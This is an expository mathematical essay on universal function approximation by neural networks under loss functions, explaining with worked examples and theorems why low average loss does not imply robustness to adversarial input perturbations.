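# Universal function approximation under a loss function, and why it does not guarantee robustness

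## Functions, losses and small changes to the input

A universal approximator is a class of functions that contains, for any target function in a stated set, a member whose error is as small as one likes. Neural networks are the best-known example. Given enough units, a network can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region to any desired accuracy. This classical result bounds the error at every point of the region, but in machine learning, error more often means the average of a loss function over the inputs that occur in practice. The loss function measures how wrong a single output is. A function is robust if its output stays correct, or changes little, when the input changes slightly. Many image classifiers with a very low average error are not robust, and a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A proof that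 a class is universal does not rule this out, partly because universality and robustness are defined differently.

### Function classes, targets and losses

A function class is a set of functions with the same kind of input and output, such as all straight lines, or all neural networks of one design under every possible setting of their weights. The target is the function that a member of the class should approximate. In applications, the target is known only through examples, each an input $x$ with its correct output, or label, $y$. We assume that these pairs come from some probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, use coffee as an example. The input lists a coffee's acidity, price, origin and three other features, and the label is a taster's quality score between 0 and 1.

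The squared loss, $\|f(x)-y\|^2$, suits numerical outputs like these. Rating a coffee 0.4 when the taster gave it 0.8 costs 0.16, and rating it 0.7 costs 0.01. The 0-1 loss is 1 for any wrong output and 0 for a right one, so it treats those two mistakes alike; it fits classification, where the output is one of a few categories. Cross-entropy loss is for classifiers that output a probability. If $p$ is the predicted probability of label 1, the loss is $-(y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p))$, which for a label of 0 or 1 is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label. For one input with label 1, the three compare as follows (the 0-1 column counts any probability above one half as a prediction of 1):

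| Predicted probability of label 1 | Squared loss | 0-1 loss | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.511 |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.916 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 1 | 4.605 |

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a single confident mistake can outweigh many good predictions. Unlike the 0-1 loss, it is also differentiable, which gradient-based training requires. *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) requires a loss to be zero exactly when the output and the label agree. Squared loss and 0-1 loss always meet this condition. Cross-entropy meets it only when the labels are 0 or 1. With a label of 0.5, even a perfect prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693.

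The average loss, which textbooks also call the risk, is the expected loss over the data distribution:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,L(f(x),y)\,].$$

With the 0-1 loss, this is the error rate. Nobody can compute the expected loss exactly because $\mathcal{D}$ is unknown, so training lowers the average loss over a finite sample instead. The expectation weights each input by how often it occurs. Petersen and Zech point out that a taster who never buys coffee below one euro will learn nothing about cheap coffee, but that this ignorance carries little risk because cheap coffee is unlikely to turn up later. This argument is sound for average loss, but it fails once something can push an input into a region where inputs rarely occur under the distribution.

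### A two-layer ReLU network

Neural networks are the function class that matters most here, and the smallest useful kind is easy to draw by hand. A unit, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed non-linear function. In a ReLU network that function is $\max(0,t)$. A two-layer network adds up $m$ such units:

$$f(x)=c+\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+b_i).$$

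Each unit splits the input space along the line, plane or hyperplane where $w_i\cdot x+b_i=0$. *On the Principles of ReLU Networks with One Hidden Layer* (2024) states in two axioms that the unit has no effect on one side and a linear effect on the other.

With a single numerical input, the graph of each unit is flat on one side of a point and a sloping straight line on the other. This point, called a knot, is at $x=-b_i/w_i$, and crossing it from left to right changes the slope of the whole network by $a_i|w_i|$. The network's graph is therefore a broken line with one knot per unit (fewer if knots coincide). *Best free knot linear spline approximation and its application to neural networks* (2024) describes networks in the same way and adds that training also determines where the knots go, because it sets the weights.

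The construction also runs backwards, from any broken line to a network. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives the recipe. Let the line start with slope $s_0$ on a piece through the point $(x_0,y_0)$, and let its slope change to $s_1,\dots,s_n$ at the successive knots $u_1<\dots<u_n$. Then

$$f(x)=s_0\,(x-x_0)+y_0+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max(0,\;x-u_j)\,(s_j-s_{j-1}).$$

The first two terms extend the first piece indefinitely, and each later unit corrects the slope from its knot onwards. Two more units give the linear term, because $t=\max(0,t)-\max(0,-t)$.

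A spike makes a good example. Let

$$g(x)=100\max(0,x-0.49)-200\max(0,x-0.50)+100\max(0,x-0.51).$$

This function is 0 up to 0.49, rises to 1 at 0.50, falls back to 0 at 0.51 and stays at 0 after that. Three units are enough for a spike of any width, but halving the width requires doubling the output weights.

With several inputs, the straight pieces become flat facets over polyhedral regions, and Petersen and Zech prove that ReLU networks of arbitrary size and depth represent every continuous piecewise-linear function and no others. Depth reduces the number of units needed per piece. When a broken line passes through another ReLU unit, a new knot appears wherever the line crosses zero, and *Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* (2026) uses this to fit $N^2$ knots with a fixed number of layers whose width grows only in proportion to $N$.

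### Perturbations, slopes and margins

A perturbation $\delta$ is a change to the input of size at most $r$, measured by a stated distance. The distance is a modelling choice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, mostly let every pixel of an image change by up to a fixed amount, as a rough stand-in for images that look the same to a person. Text has no such obvious distance. Sun and colleagues give the example of swapping "I am happy" and "I am sad", which leaves the correct answer unchanged if the task is to identify sentence structure but reverses it if the task is to detect sentiment. The allowed perturbations should include only changes that preserve the correct output, since otherwise a function would have to be wrong to be stable.

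The Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity to such changes. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for all } x,x',$$

and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest $L$ for which this holds. For a broken line, that is the steepest slope. The spike $g$ has Lipschitz constant 100, so moving the input by 0.01 can move the output by a full unit.

The exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is hard to find, but an upper bound is easy, because the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and the ReLU step has constant 1. For $g$, the hidden layer contributes $\sqrt{3}$ and the output layer $\sqrt{60{,}000}$. The resulting bound is about 424, more than four times the true value of 100, even though $g$ has only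 three units. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with controlled Lipschitz constants, that such products are typically far too pessimistic.

A classifier needs one more notion. Its label jumps from one class to another at the decision boundary, so no classifier with more than one possible answer can be Lipschitz. The scores behind the label can be. The network gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest, and the margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. If the scores are $L$-Lipschitz in ordinary Euclidean distance, no perturbation smaller than

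$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can change the prediction. The $\sqrt{2}$ allows for the worst case, in which the leading score falls while its rival rises. A margin of 2 with $L=10$ secures a radius of about 0.14, and such a proven radius is a certificate. The margin alone proves nothing: multiplying every score by a thousand multiplies the margin and the Lipschitz constant alike and leaves the radius where it was. A certificate also concerns stability only. Brau and colleagues note that around an input on which the model is confidently wrong, it guarantees that the model stays wrong.

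### The worst-case loss beside the average loss

To count correctness and stability together, one can put the perturbation inside the loss. Mądry and colleagues do this with a formula whose ancestry they trace through robust optimization to the statistician Abraham Wald:

$$R_r(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

This is the worst-case loss. Keeping the label $y$ fixed while the input moves relies on the assumption that the perturbations are harmless. At $r=0$ the worst-case loss equals the average loss, and for larger $r$ it is at least as large, because $\delta=0$ is always allowed. With the 0-1 loss, it is the share of inputs that the classifier already gets wrong or that some allowed perturbation would make it get wrong.

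The spike shows how far average loss and worst-case loss can differ. Suppose the target is 0 everywhere, inputs fall uniformly between 0 and 1, and $g$ is the approximation. Its average squared loss is about 0.0067. If perturbations of up to 0.05 are allowed, every input between 0.45 and 0.55 can reach the tip of the spike, where the loss is 1, and the worst-case loss is about 0.107, sixteen times as much. Random noise of the same size, uniform between −0.05 and 0.05, would leave the average at 0.0067, since it moves as many inputs off the spike as onto it. Brau and colleagues report the same pattern for real networks, where harmful perturbations take fairly little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large.

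A small worst-case loss gives a guarantee that a small average loss does not, because it covers every perturbation in the stated set, including those nobody has tried. The maximum in the formula is hard to compute for a real network, so one usually approximates it by searching for a bad perturbation. If the search misses the worst perturbation, the function looks safer than it is. Adversarial training trains the network to lower this approximate maximum.

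### How adversarial examples came to light

The problem first appeared as a security question. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) dates the concern to 2004 work on linear spam filters, which a sender could deceive with a few well-chosen edits to an email. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted openly in 2017), extended the attack to non-linear classifiers, including neural networks. They used gradient descent to lower the classifier's score while keeping the altered input within a maximum distance of the original. The classifier soon mistook an altered handwritten 3 for a 7, though it hardly resembled one, and adding 5 to 10 keywords to malicious PDF files made a linear detector fail almost every time. They also remarked that minimizing the average loss does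 little to constrain the score where data are scarce. Independently, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. On some datasets, people could not see any difference between the altered image and the original. According to the summary in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the same altered image often fooled networks with a different design or different training data, and shallow models were vulnerable too.

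Szegedy and colleagues already connected the finding to Lipschitz constants. They bounded the constant of each layer, multiplied the bounds and found that the layers of a trained image classifier could amplify a small change considerably. They noted that a small bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist. The true constant may be much lower than the bound, as it is for the spike.

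### Three questions

Petersen and Zech divide the learning problem into approximation (how good the best member of the class is), optimization (whether training finds the minimum on the sample) and generalization (whether a low loss on the sample means a low loss on new data). Success on all three yields a function with a small average loss, such as $g$. Robustness therefore requires three different questions, each with its own answer: does the class contain a function that is both accurate and stable, does the loss distinguish that function from an unstable one, and does training find it?

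In the spike example, a three-unit network matches the target exactly when all its output weights are zero. Average loss barely distinguishes this network from $g$, since both have an average squared loss below 0.01, but the worst-case loss is 0 for this network and 0.107 for $g$. If training uses twenty random examples, the probability that none falls between 0.49 and 0.51 is about two in three. In that case both functions fit the sample perfectly, and which one training produces depends on the starting weights and the algorithm.

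## What it means to approximate any target under a loss, and when it is possible

We must fix the targets, the loss and the distribution of inputs before we can ask precisely whether a class contains an accurate function for every target. The classical theorems measure accuracy as a distance between two functions. Sun and colleagues instead include the loss in the definition of universality. Their definition is closer to how people train and test networks, but it applies to fewer problems than it first appears to.

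### A definition built on the target's graph

The graph of a function $f$ is the set of all pairs $(x,f(x))$. The definition requires the loss $L$ to be integrable in each of its two arguments. The targets form a set $\mathcal{F}$ of measurable functions (a technical condition that any function met in practice satisfies), and for each target $f$ there must be a probability measure $\mu_f$ with

$$\mu_f\ll\mathcal{D}\quad\text{and}\quad\mu_f(\mathrm{graph}(f))=1.$$

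A subset $\mathcal{U}$ of these targets counts as a universal function approximator when, whichever target $f$ and tolerance $\varepsilon>0$ one picks, some member $\hat f$ of $\mathcal{U}$ satisfies

$$\int L(\hat f(x),y)\,d\mu_f(x,y)<\varepsilon.$$

Because $\mu_f$ puts all its probability on the graph, where $y=f(x)$, the integral is the average of $L(\hat f(x),f(x))$, and the target itself would score 0. The symbol $\ll$ denotes absolute continuity, which means that any set of pairs with probability 0 under the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ also has probability 0 under $\mu_f$. The average therefore covers only pairs that the data can produce. Integrability is meant to keep such averages finite. Integrability over the whole real line would exclude squared loss, since the area under $(a-y)^2$ is infinite, so for numerical outputs it has to mean integrability over a bounded range or against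 a probability distribution.

For a spam filter, the natural $\mu_f$ is the distribution of emails whose label agrees with $f$. If $f$ is the true rule and a tenth of the labels in $\mathcal{D}$ are mistakes, this choice discards that tenth. But the definition requires only that some suitable measure exist, so a measure covering only one sender's emails would also qualify. An approximator could then reach zero loss and still misclassify everyone else's emails. Avoiding this requires fixing $\mu_f$ in advance, most obviously by conditioning $\mathcal{D}$ on the graph of $f$.

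Absolute continuity has a further consequence that is easy to miss. Sun and colleagues require the data distribution to be absolutely continuous with respect to the product measure $P_X\times P_Y$, which describes an input and a label drawn independently of each other. Under the product measure, the graph of $f$ has probability

$$(P_X\times P_Y)(\mathrm{graph}(f))=\int P_Y(\{f(x)\})\,dP_X(x).$$

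With ten equally common labels, this is 0.1 for every function. But if the label distribution has no atoms, meaning that no single value has positive probability, as with a coffee score that can be any real number between 0 and 1, then $P_Y(\{f(x)\})$ is 0 for every $x$. The graph then has probability 0 under the product measure, and therefore under $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mu_f$. This contradicts $\mu_f(\mathrm{graph}(f))=1$, so $\mathcal{F}$ is empty. Removing the noise from the labels does not help, because a distribution that puts all its probability on such a graph is not absolutely continuous with respect to the product measure.

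The definition behaves even more oddly in mixed cases such as daily rainfall, which is exactly zero with positive probability and otherwise varies continuously. The graph of a forecast that is sometimes zero has positive probability, but only because of the dry days, so $\mu_f$ covers only dry days and errors on rainy days don't count. The definition is better suited to discrete labels, such as the categories of a classifier or a coffee score rounded to two decimals. With a finite set of labels, the choice of loss hardly matters. If the smallest loss for a wrong label is $c>0$ and the largest is $C$, the average loss lies between $c$ times and $C$ times the error rate, so a class that is universal under one such loss is universal under all of them.

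For numerical targets the remedy is to drop the product measure and average over the input distribution $P$ directly. A class is then universal under $L$ if, for every target $f$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, it contains $\hat f$ with

$$\int L(\hat f(x),f(x))\,dP(x)<\varepsilon.$$

This repair leaves the purpose of the original definition intact, and it puts continuous outputs on the same footing as labels. (Sun and colleagues use their own version to argue that stability, measured in a network's internal representation, need not cost accuracy.)

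### Uniform, average and 0-1 approximation

The theorems about neural networks mostly speak of distances rather than losses. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, matches the distance to the application. Where a network must do well on all inputs in a compact set $K$ (closed and bounded, in ordinary space) at once, the right measure is the uniform error, $\sup_{x\in K}|\hat f(x)-f(x)|$. Where average performance matters, it is the $L^p$ error,

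$$\|\hat f-f\|_p=\Big(\int|\hat f(x)-f(x)|^p\,dP(x)\Big)^{1/p},\qquad 1\le p<\infty.$$

For $p=2$, the square of this error is the average squared loss. Classification needs a third measure, the probability that $\hat f$ and $f$ give different labels.

A target with a jump pulls the three apart. Let $f$ be 0 for negative inputs and 1 from zero onwards, with inputs uniform between −1 and 1. Two ReLU units make a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a stretch of width $w$ around zero:

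$$r(x)=\frac{\max(0,x+w/2)-\max(0,x-w/2)}{w}.$$

| Measure of error | Value for the ramp | At $w=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform error | $1/2$, whatever the width | 0.5 |
| $L^2$ error | $\sqrt{w/24}$ | 0.020 |
| Share of wrong labels, with the threshold at $1/2$ | 0 | 0 |

Hornik uses a jump like this one as a counterexample because no continuous function comes closer than $1/2$ to it at every point. Shrinking $w$ makes the ramp's average error as small as one likes, but its slope $1/w$ grows without limit.

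On a compact set, uniform approximation is the strongest of these notions. If the error is below $\varepsilon$ at every point, the $L^p$ error is also below $\varepsilon$ for any input distribution. Hutter's tutorial slides, *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*, extend this to any finite measure on the set. A small $L^p$ error does not guarantee a small uniform error, as the ramp shows.

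Uniform approximation also gives a small average loss, provided that the target is bounded and the loss is continuous and vanishes when its two arguments agree. Suppose the target's values lie between $-B$ and $B$, and keep the approximation error below 1. All the pairs $(\hat f(x),f(x))$ then lie in the closed square with sides from $-B-1$ to $B+1$. A continuous function on a closed, bounded square is uniformly continuous, so for every $\varepsilon$ there is a single $\delta\le1$ such that $|a-b|<\delta$ implies

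$$L(a,b)=|L(a,b)-L(b,b)|<\varepsilon$$

throughout the square. A uniform error below $\delta$ therefore makes the loss less than $\varepsilon$ at each input, and so on average. Boundedness matters for losses that grow steeper at large values. With $L(a,b)=|a^3-b^3|$, an error of 0.01 costs about 0.03 near $b=1$ and about 30,000 near $b=1000$.

For $L^p$ approximation the link to the loss runs through a growth condition. If $L(a,b)\le C|a-b|^p$, then

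$$\int L(\hat f,f)\,dP\le C\,\|\hat f-f\|_p^p,$$

and the average loss goes to zero with the $L^p$ error. Squared loss meets the condition with $p=2$ and absolute loss with $p=1$. The exponents have to match. For a zero target and inputs uniform between 0 and 1, a triangular spike of height 100 and base 0.0003 has an average absolute error of only 0.015 but an average squared loss of 1. Making such spikes taller and narrower can send the first number to zero while the second stays put.

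Neither argument covers the 0-1 loss, because it is discontinuous where the output equals the target, so a numerical output of 0.999 for a target of 1 counts as wrong. Classifiers avoid this problem by applying a threshold to a numerical score to get the label. If the target takes the values 0 and 1 and the threshold is $1/2$, a wrong label requires an error of at least $1/2$ in the score, so Markov's inequality bounds the share of wrong labels by $2^p\|\hat f-f\|_p^p$. For example, an average squared loss of 0.0025 keeps the error rate at or below 1%. A class that is universal in $L^2$ is therefore also universal for binary classification once its outputs are thresholded.

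The compactness assumption matters for uniform approximation. On the whole real line, no ReLU network approximates $\sin x$ uniformly well. The network's graph has finitely many straight pieces, so the last one extends to infinity. If that piece slopes, the error grows without bound; if it is flat, it misses the sine's peaks or its troughs by at least 1. Average error under a probability distribution is easier to make small, because inputs far from the origin have little weight.

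### Noisy labels and the lowest possible risk

In all of this the correct output is exactly $f(x)$. Real labels vary even for the same input, and then no function brings the average loss to zero. The lowest average loss that any measurable function can approach is the Bayes risk, $R^*$. Under squared loss it is easy to compute. Writing $\eta(x)$ for the mean label at input $x$,

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\,(f(x)-\eta(x))^2+\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x),$$

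provided that the labels have finite variance. If repeated tastings of the same coffee scatter with a standard deviation of 0.1, the second term is 0.01 and no model can do better. A class that approximates $\eta$ in $L^2$ brings the first term as close to zero as one likes.

A class is dense in a space of functions if every function in that space has members of the class arbitrarily close to it. Steinwart and Christmann, in *Support Vector Machines*, a textbook on kernel methods, are the usual reference for the general principle that a dense class reaches the lowest possible risk. The following conditions are enough: the class lies in $L^p(P)$ and is dense there; the loss $L(a,y)$ is continuous in the prediction $a$; and it grows no faster than

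$$L(a,y)\le b(y)+C|a|^p,\qquad\mathbb{E}\,b(y)<\infty.$$

Under these conditions, the infimum of $R(f)$ over the class equals $R^*$.

The proof first shows that it is enough to approximate bounded functions. It starts with any function whose risk is close to $R^*$ and replaces its values by 0 wherever they exceed $n$ in magnitude. The loss on those inputs is now at most $b(y)$, and the inputs become rare as $n$ grows, so the risk of the truncated function approaches that of the original. The proof then uses density to choose a sequence in the class that converges to the truncated function in $L^p$. A subsequence converges at almost every input, and because the loss is continuous, its values converge there too. The growth condition prevents rare, huge predictions from keeping the average loss high, so the risks also converge.

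Each of the two conditions on the loss, continuity and limited growth, excludes a common loss. Cross-entropy, as a function of a predicted probability, is infinite when the model assigns the correct label probability zero, so it fails the growth condition. Written as a function of a score $s$ from which the model computes the probability, the loss for label 1 is $\log(1+e^{-s})$, which is at most $\log 2+|s|$ and so satisfies the condition with $p=1$. The 0-1 loss is not continuous, so it needs a separate argument. For labels 0 and 1, let $\eta(x)$ be the probability of label 1. The best classifier predicts 1 wherever $\eta$ is at least $1/2$. Thresholding an approximation $\hat f$ at $1/2$ instead gives a different label only where $\hat f$ is at least as far from $\eta$ as $\eta$ is from $1/2$. A different label at $x$ raises the error probability there by $|2\eta(x)-1|$, so the total excess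 is at most $2\,\mathbb{E}|\hat f-\eta|$. Density in $L^1$ is therefore enough to get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error rate. If a tenth of the labels are random mistakes that nothing in the input predicts, that rate is 10%.

### One hidden layer

George Cybenko gave the best-known proof that neural networks are dense in 1989, for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoidal units, whose output rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. His argument, which Hornik adopts and extends, is by contradiction. If the networks were not dense in the continuous functions on a compact set, the Hahn–Banach theorem would supply a non-zero linear functional that is 0 on every network. Such a functional is integration against a signed measure $\sigma$, one that may give sets negative as well as positive weight. For an activation function $\psi$ this means

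$$\int\psi(a\cdot x-\theta)\,d\sigma(x)=0\quad\text{for all }a,\theta.$$

Multiplying $a$ and $\theta$ by a large number makes a sigmoidal unit approximately a step function that is 0 on one side of a hyperplane and 1 on the other. In the limit, the measure $\sigma$ gives weight zero to every half-space. Only the zero measure does that, which contradicts the assumption that $\sigma$ is nonzero.

Hornik showed that the activation need not be S-shaped. Any bounded, non-constant activation makes one-hidden-layer networks dense in $L^p$ for every finite measure on the inputs. (The printed theorem has "unbounded", evidently a misprint, since the abstract and the proof both assume a bounded activation.) If the activation is also continuous, the networks approximate every continuous function uniformly on compact sets. He concluded that the architecture, rather than any particular activation, makes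 networks universal. Hornik also points out that an unbounded activation works if some network built from it is bounded and non-constant. ReLU meets this condition because the two-unit ramp is such a network.

A corollary of Hornik's $L^p$ theorem frames much of the later debate. For any measurable target, a network can be uniformly close to it on a compact set that holds all but a small share of the probability. The corollary gives no bound on the error for the remaining inputs. Hornik also proves a stronger result for smooth activations. If the activation is non-constant and bounded and has $m$ continuous derivatives, a single network can approximate both a similarly smooth target and its derivatives up to order $m$, uniformly on compact sets. So some network in the class has nearly the right slopes as well as nearly the right values, but the theorem doesn't identify which one.

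Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that one-hidden-layer networks are dense in the continuous functions on compact sets if and only if the activation is not a polynomial. The same equivalence holds in $L^p$ for finite measures that have a density and are supported on a compact set. Both results assume that the activation is bounded on every bounded interval and that the closure of its set of discontinuities has measure zero.

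The core of the proof takes a few lines. With one input and a smooth activation $\psi$, the difference quotient

$$\frac{\psi((w+h)x+\theta)-\psi(wx+\theta)}{h}$$

is a network with two units. As $h$ shrinks, it tends to the derivative with respect to $w$, which at $w=0$ is $x\,\psi'(\theta)$. Differentiating $k$ times gives $x^k\psi^{(k)}(\theta)$. Since $\psi$ is not a polynomial, for every $k$ there is a $\theta$ at which the $k$-th derivative is not zero, and dividing by that number leaves $x^k$. So networks approximate every power of $x$ and hence every polynomial. Weierstrass's theorem, by which polynomials approximate every continuous function on an interval, does the rest.

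A network with exponential activations, for example, can approximate $x^2$ by $(e^{hx}+e^{-hx}-2)/h^2$. With $h=0.1$, this is accurate to within 0.00084 for all $x$ between −1 and 1. The output weights are then 100, 100 and −200, and the three large terms nearly cancel. Approximating $x^k$ this way takes weights of the order of $1/h^k$, or about ten billion for $x^{10}$ at the same $h$. The proof shows that such a network exists, but not that a computer could store it accurately or that training could find it.

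Activations with kinks or jumps require an extra step. Leshno and colleagues smooth the activation by averaging shifted copies of it, weighted by a smooth bump. Finite sums of shifted copies are networks, so networks can approximate the smoothed version. If some smoothed version is not a polynomial, the derivative argument applies to it. If all of them are polynomials, the original activation must equal a polynomial except on a set of measure zero. For ReLU with one input, these steps are unnecessary because a network can exactly represent a broken line through closely spaced points on the target's graph.

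The passage to several inputs uses ridge functions, which depend on the input only through one weighted sum, as $g(a\cdot x)$ does. Sums of ridge functions approximate every continuous function of several variables on compact sets. The product of two inputs is a small example:

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14\big[(x_1+x_2)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2\big].$$

Once networks can approximate any function of one variable, they can approximate each ridge function in such a sum, and the sum of these networks approximates the multivariable function.

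The bias cannot be dropped in general. Leshno and colleagues give the example of a sine activation without a bias. Every network is then a weighted sum of terms $\sin(wx)$, which is an odd function, so it cannot closely approximate the even function $\cos x$ on the interval from −1 to 1. With a bias of $\pi/2$, a single unit computes the cosine exactly, since $\sin(x+\pi/2)=\cos x$.

### Quadratic units at fixed depth

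The "only if" half of the theorem is easy to see with the activation $t^2$. A network with one hidden layer computes

$$c+\sum_{i=1}^m a_i(w_i\cdot x+b_i)^2,$$

which is a polynomial of degree at most 2 however large $m$ is. More units give more ways of writing the same quadratics. For the target $x^3$ on the interval from −1 to 1, the best quadratic in the uniform sense is $\tfrac34x$, with an error of $1/4$. Average loss is no way out. For uniform inputs, the best approximation in mean square is $\tfrac35x$, and its average squared loss is $4/175$, or about 0.023. A million more units would not lower either number.

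The failure depends on the input distribution. If only three different inputs occur, a quadratic can pass through any three target values, so the class is universal under that distribution. Hornik therefore limits his remark about polynomial activations to reasonably rich sets of inputs.

A second hidden layer of quadratic units raises the maximum degree to 4, and each further layer doubles it, so any fixed depth still limits the degree. Without a limit on depth, even narrow networks are enough. *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (2025) reports that for polynomial activations of degree 2 or higher, a width of $d_x+d_y+2$ suffices, where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs. With one input and one output, that is four units per layer. The theorem of Leshno and colleagues therefore concerns networks that grow in width, and whether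 an activation is adequate depends on whether the network may grow in width or in depth.

### Narrow networks of unlimited depth

Patrick Kidger and Terry Lyons studied the narrow case for a wide range of activations in *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks* (2019). Their construction computes the units of a wide layer one after another instead of side by side. In each layer, $d_x$ units carry the input forward unchanged, $d_y$ units hold the running totals of the outputs, and one more computes the next unit of the wide layer. ReLU units can pass a number along unchanged because $\max(0,x+N)-N=x$ when $N$ is large enough. The construction turns a shallow network with a thousand hidden units into one about a thousand layers deep and $d_x+d_y+1$ units wide.

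That construction gives an upper bound on the necessary width, and for some settings the exact minimum is known. *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2020) was the first to determine it, for ReLU networks and $L^p$ approximation on all of $\mathbb{R}^{d_x}$. *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* (2023) found a slightly smaller value on the unit cube. On the whole space, with volume as the measure, a network must also fall to zero far from the origin to have a finite $L^p$ error, which takes extra width. The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the exact minimum for uniform approximation with one output by networks using leaky ReLU, an activation that keeps a small slope for negative inputs. The right-hand column applies the formulas to 28-by-28-pixel images with ten classes, except in the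 last row, which has a single output.

| Approximation | Activation | Width needed at unlimited depth | 784 inputs, 10 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L^p$, whole space | ReLU | exactly $\max\{d_x+1,d_y\}$ | 785 |
| $L^p$, unit cube | ReLU | exactly $\max\{d_x,d_y,2\}$ | 784 |
| Uniform, compact set | ReLU | at most $d_x+d_y+1$ | 795 |
| Uniform, compact set, one output | leaky ReLU | exactly $d_x+1$ | 785 |

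A network narrower than the minimum width is not universal, however deep it is. For example, a ReLU network with 783 units per layer cannot approximate every target function on these images, even if error is averaged over inputs.

Uniform approximation can require wider networks than $L^p$ approximation. For targets that trace a curve in the plane as one input runs from 0 to 1, a width of 2 is enough in $L^p$ by the formula of Park and colleagues, but *Achieve the Minimum Width of Neural Networks for Universal Approximation* (2022) lists 3 as the exact minimum for uniform approximation by ReLU networks. The difference arises when the target curve crosses itself. Every curve close enough to it must then cross itself too, but layers of width 2 with one-to-one activations can only bend and stretch the line, not make it pass through itself. In $L^p$, the network's curve can approach the crossing,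 go around the loose end during a tiny interval of inputs, and resume on the other side. This detour is far from the target, but it takes up so little probability that it adds little to the $L^p$ error. Park and colleagues prove that if threshold units, which can jump, are added, the $L^p$ formula also holds for uniform approximation.

### One network for a family of distributions

The $L^p$ theorems fix the input distribution first and then produce a network for it. Ceylan and Prömel (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Approximation Property of Neural Networks*, reverse the emphasis and ask for one network that works under every distribution in a family $\mathcal{M}$. They prove that for every bounded, measurable target $f$ and every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a network $\hat f$ with

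$$\sup_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}\int\|\hat f(x)-f(x)\|\,d\nu(x)<\varepsilon,$$

provided that $\mathcal{M}$ is compact in a certain strong sense. The result holds for ReLU networks of width $d_x+d_y+1$ and for networks with one hidden layer and a continuous, bounded, non-constant activation, among others.

Everything hangs on the compactness condition. It implies that one finite measure $\mu$ dominates the family, so that every $\nu$ in $\mathcal{M}$ has a density with respect to $\mu$, and that these densities are uniformly integrable. In practical terms, a set with a small enough $\mu$-measure has a small probability under all members of the family at once. When the densities have a common upper bound $C$, the proof is a single line:

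$$\int\|\hat f-f\|\,d\nu=\int\|\hat f-f\|\,\frac{d\nu}{d\mu}\,d\mu\le C\int\|\hat f-f\|\,d\mu.$$

If the densities are all bounded by $C$, an $L^1$ approximation under $\mu$ with error below $\varepsilon/C$ has error below $\varepsilon$ under every measure in the family. For densities without a common bound, Ceylan and Prömel replace the $p$-th power in the $L^p$ error with a convex function fitted to the family, which gives an Orlicz space. They prove that networks are dense in this space, then use a version of Hölder's inequality to bound the error under every measure in the family.

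One example is the set of all distributions $\nu$ whose relative entropy with respect to a nominal distribution $\mu$ stays below a fixed limit. Relative entropy is the average of $\log(d\nu/d\mu)$ under $\nu$, and it measures how far $\nu$ is from $\mu$. Moving all the probability onto a set with nominal probability $q$ requires a relative entropy of at least $\log(1/q)$, so with a limit of 1 an adversary can do this only for sets with $q\ge0.37$. With the same limit, however, the adversary can put about 9.5% of the inputs into a set that nominally has one chance in a million, and about 4% into a set with one chance in a trillion. Uniform integrability means that the largest share the adversary can put into a set goes to zero as the set's nominal probability does, which happens here, though slowly.

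An adversary who perturbs inputs is under no such constraint. Suppose that inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and that the adversary may move each by up to 0.05. For any point $c$ between 0.05 and 0.95, it can move every input within 0.05 of $c$ to $c$ itself and so put a tenth of the probability on a single point. A measure that dominated all the resulting distributions would have to give positive weight to every such $c$, but no finite measure can give positive weight to uncountably many points. The theorem still does not apply if the adversary spreads the tenth over a tiny interval instead of a point, because the share stays near 0.1 however short the interval becomes. So $\mathcal{M}$ cannot include all the distributions that an unrestricted adversary of this kind could choose.

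Ceylan and Prömel exclude the extreme case, the family of all point masses on the interval from 0 to 1. A small error under every distribution in that family means a small error at every point, so the theorem would imply uniform approximation. This is impossible for a target that jumps by 1, because any continuous network has a worst-case error of at least $1/2$ near the jump. Older theorems already give uniform approximation for continuous targets, so the exclusion matters most for targets with jumps, such as the labels of a classifier.

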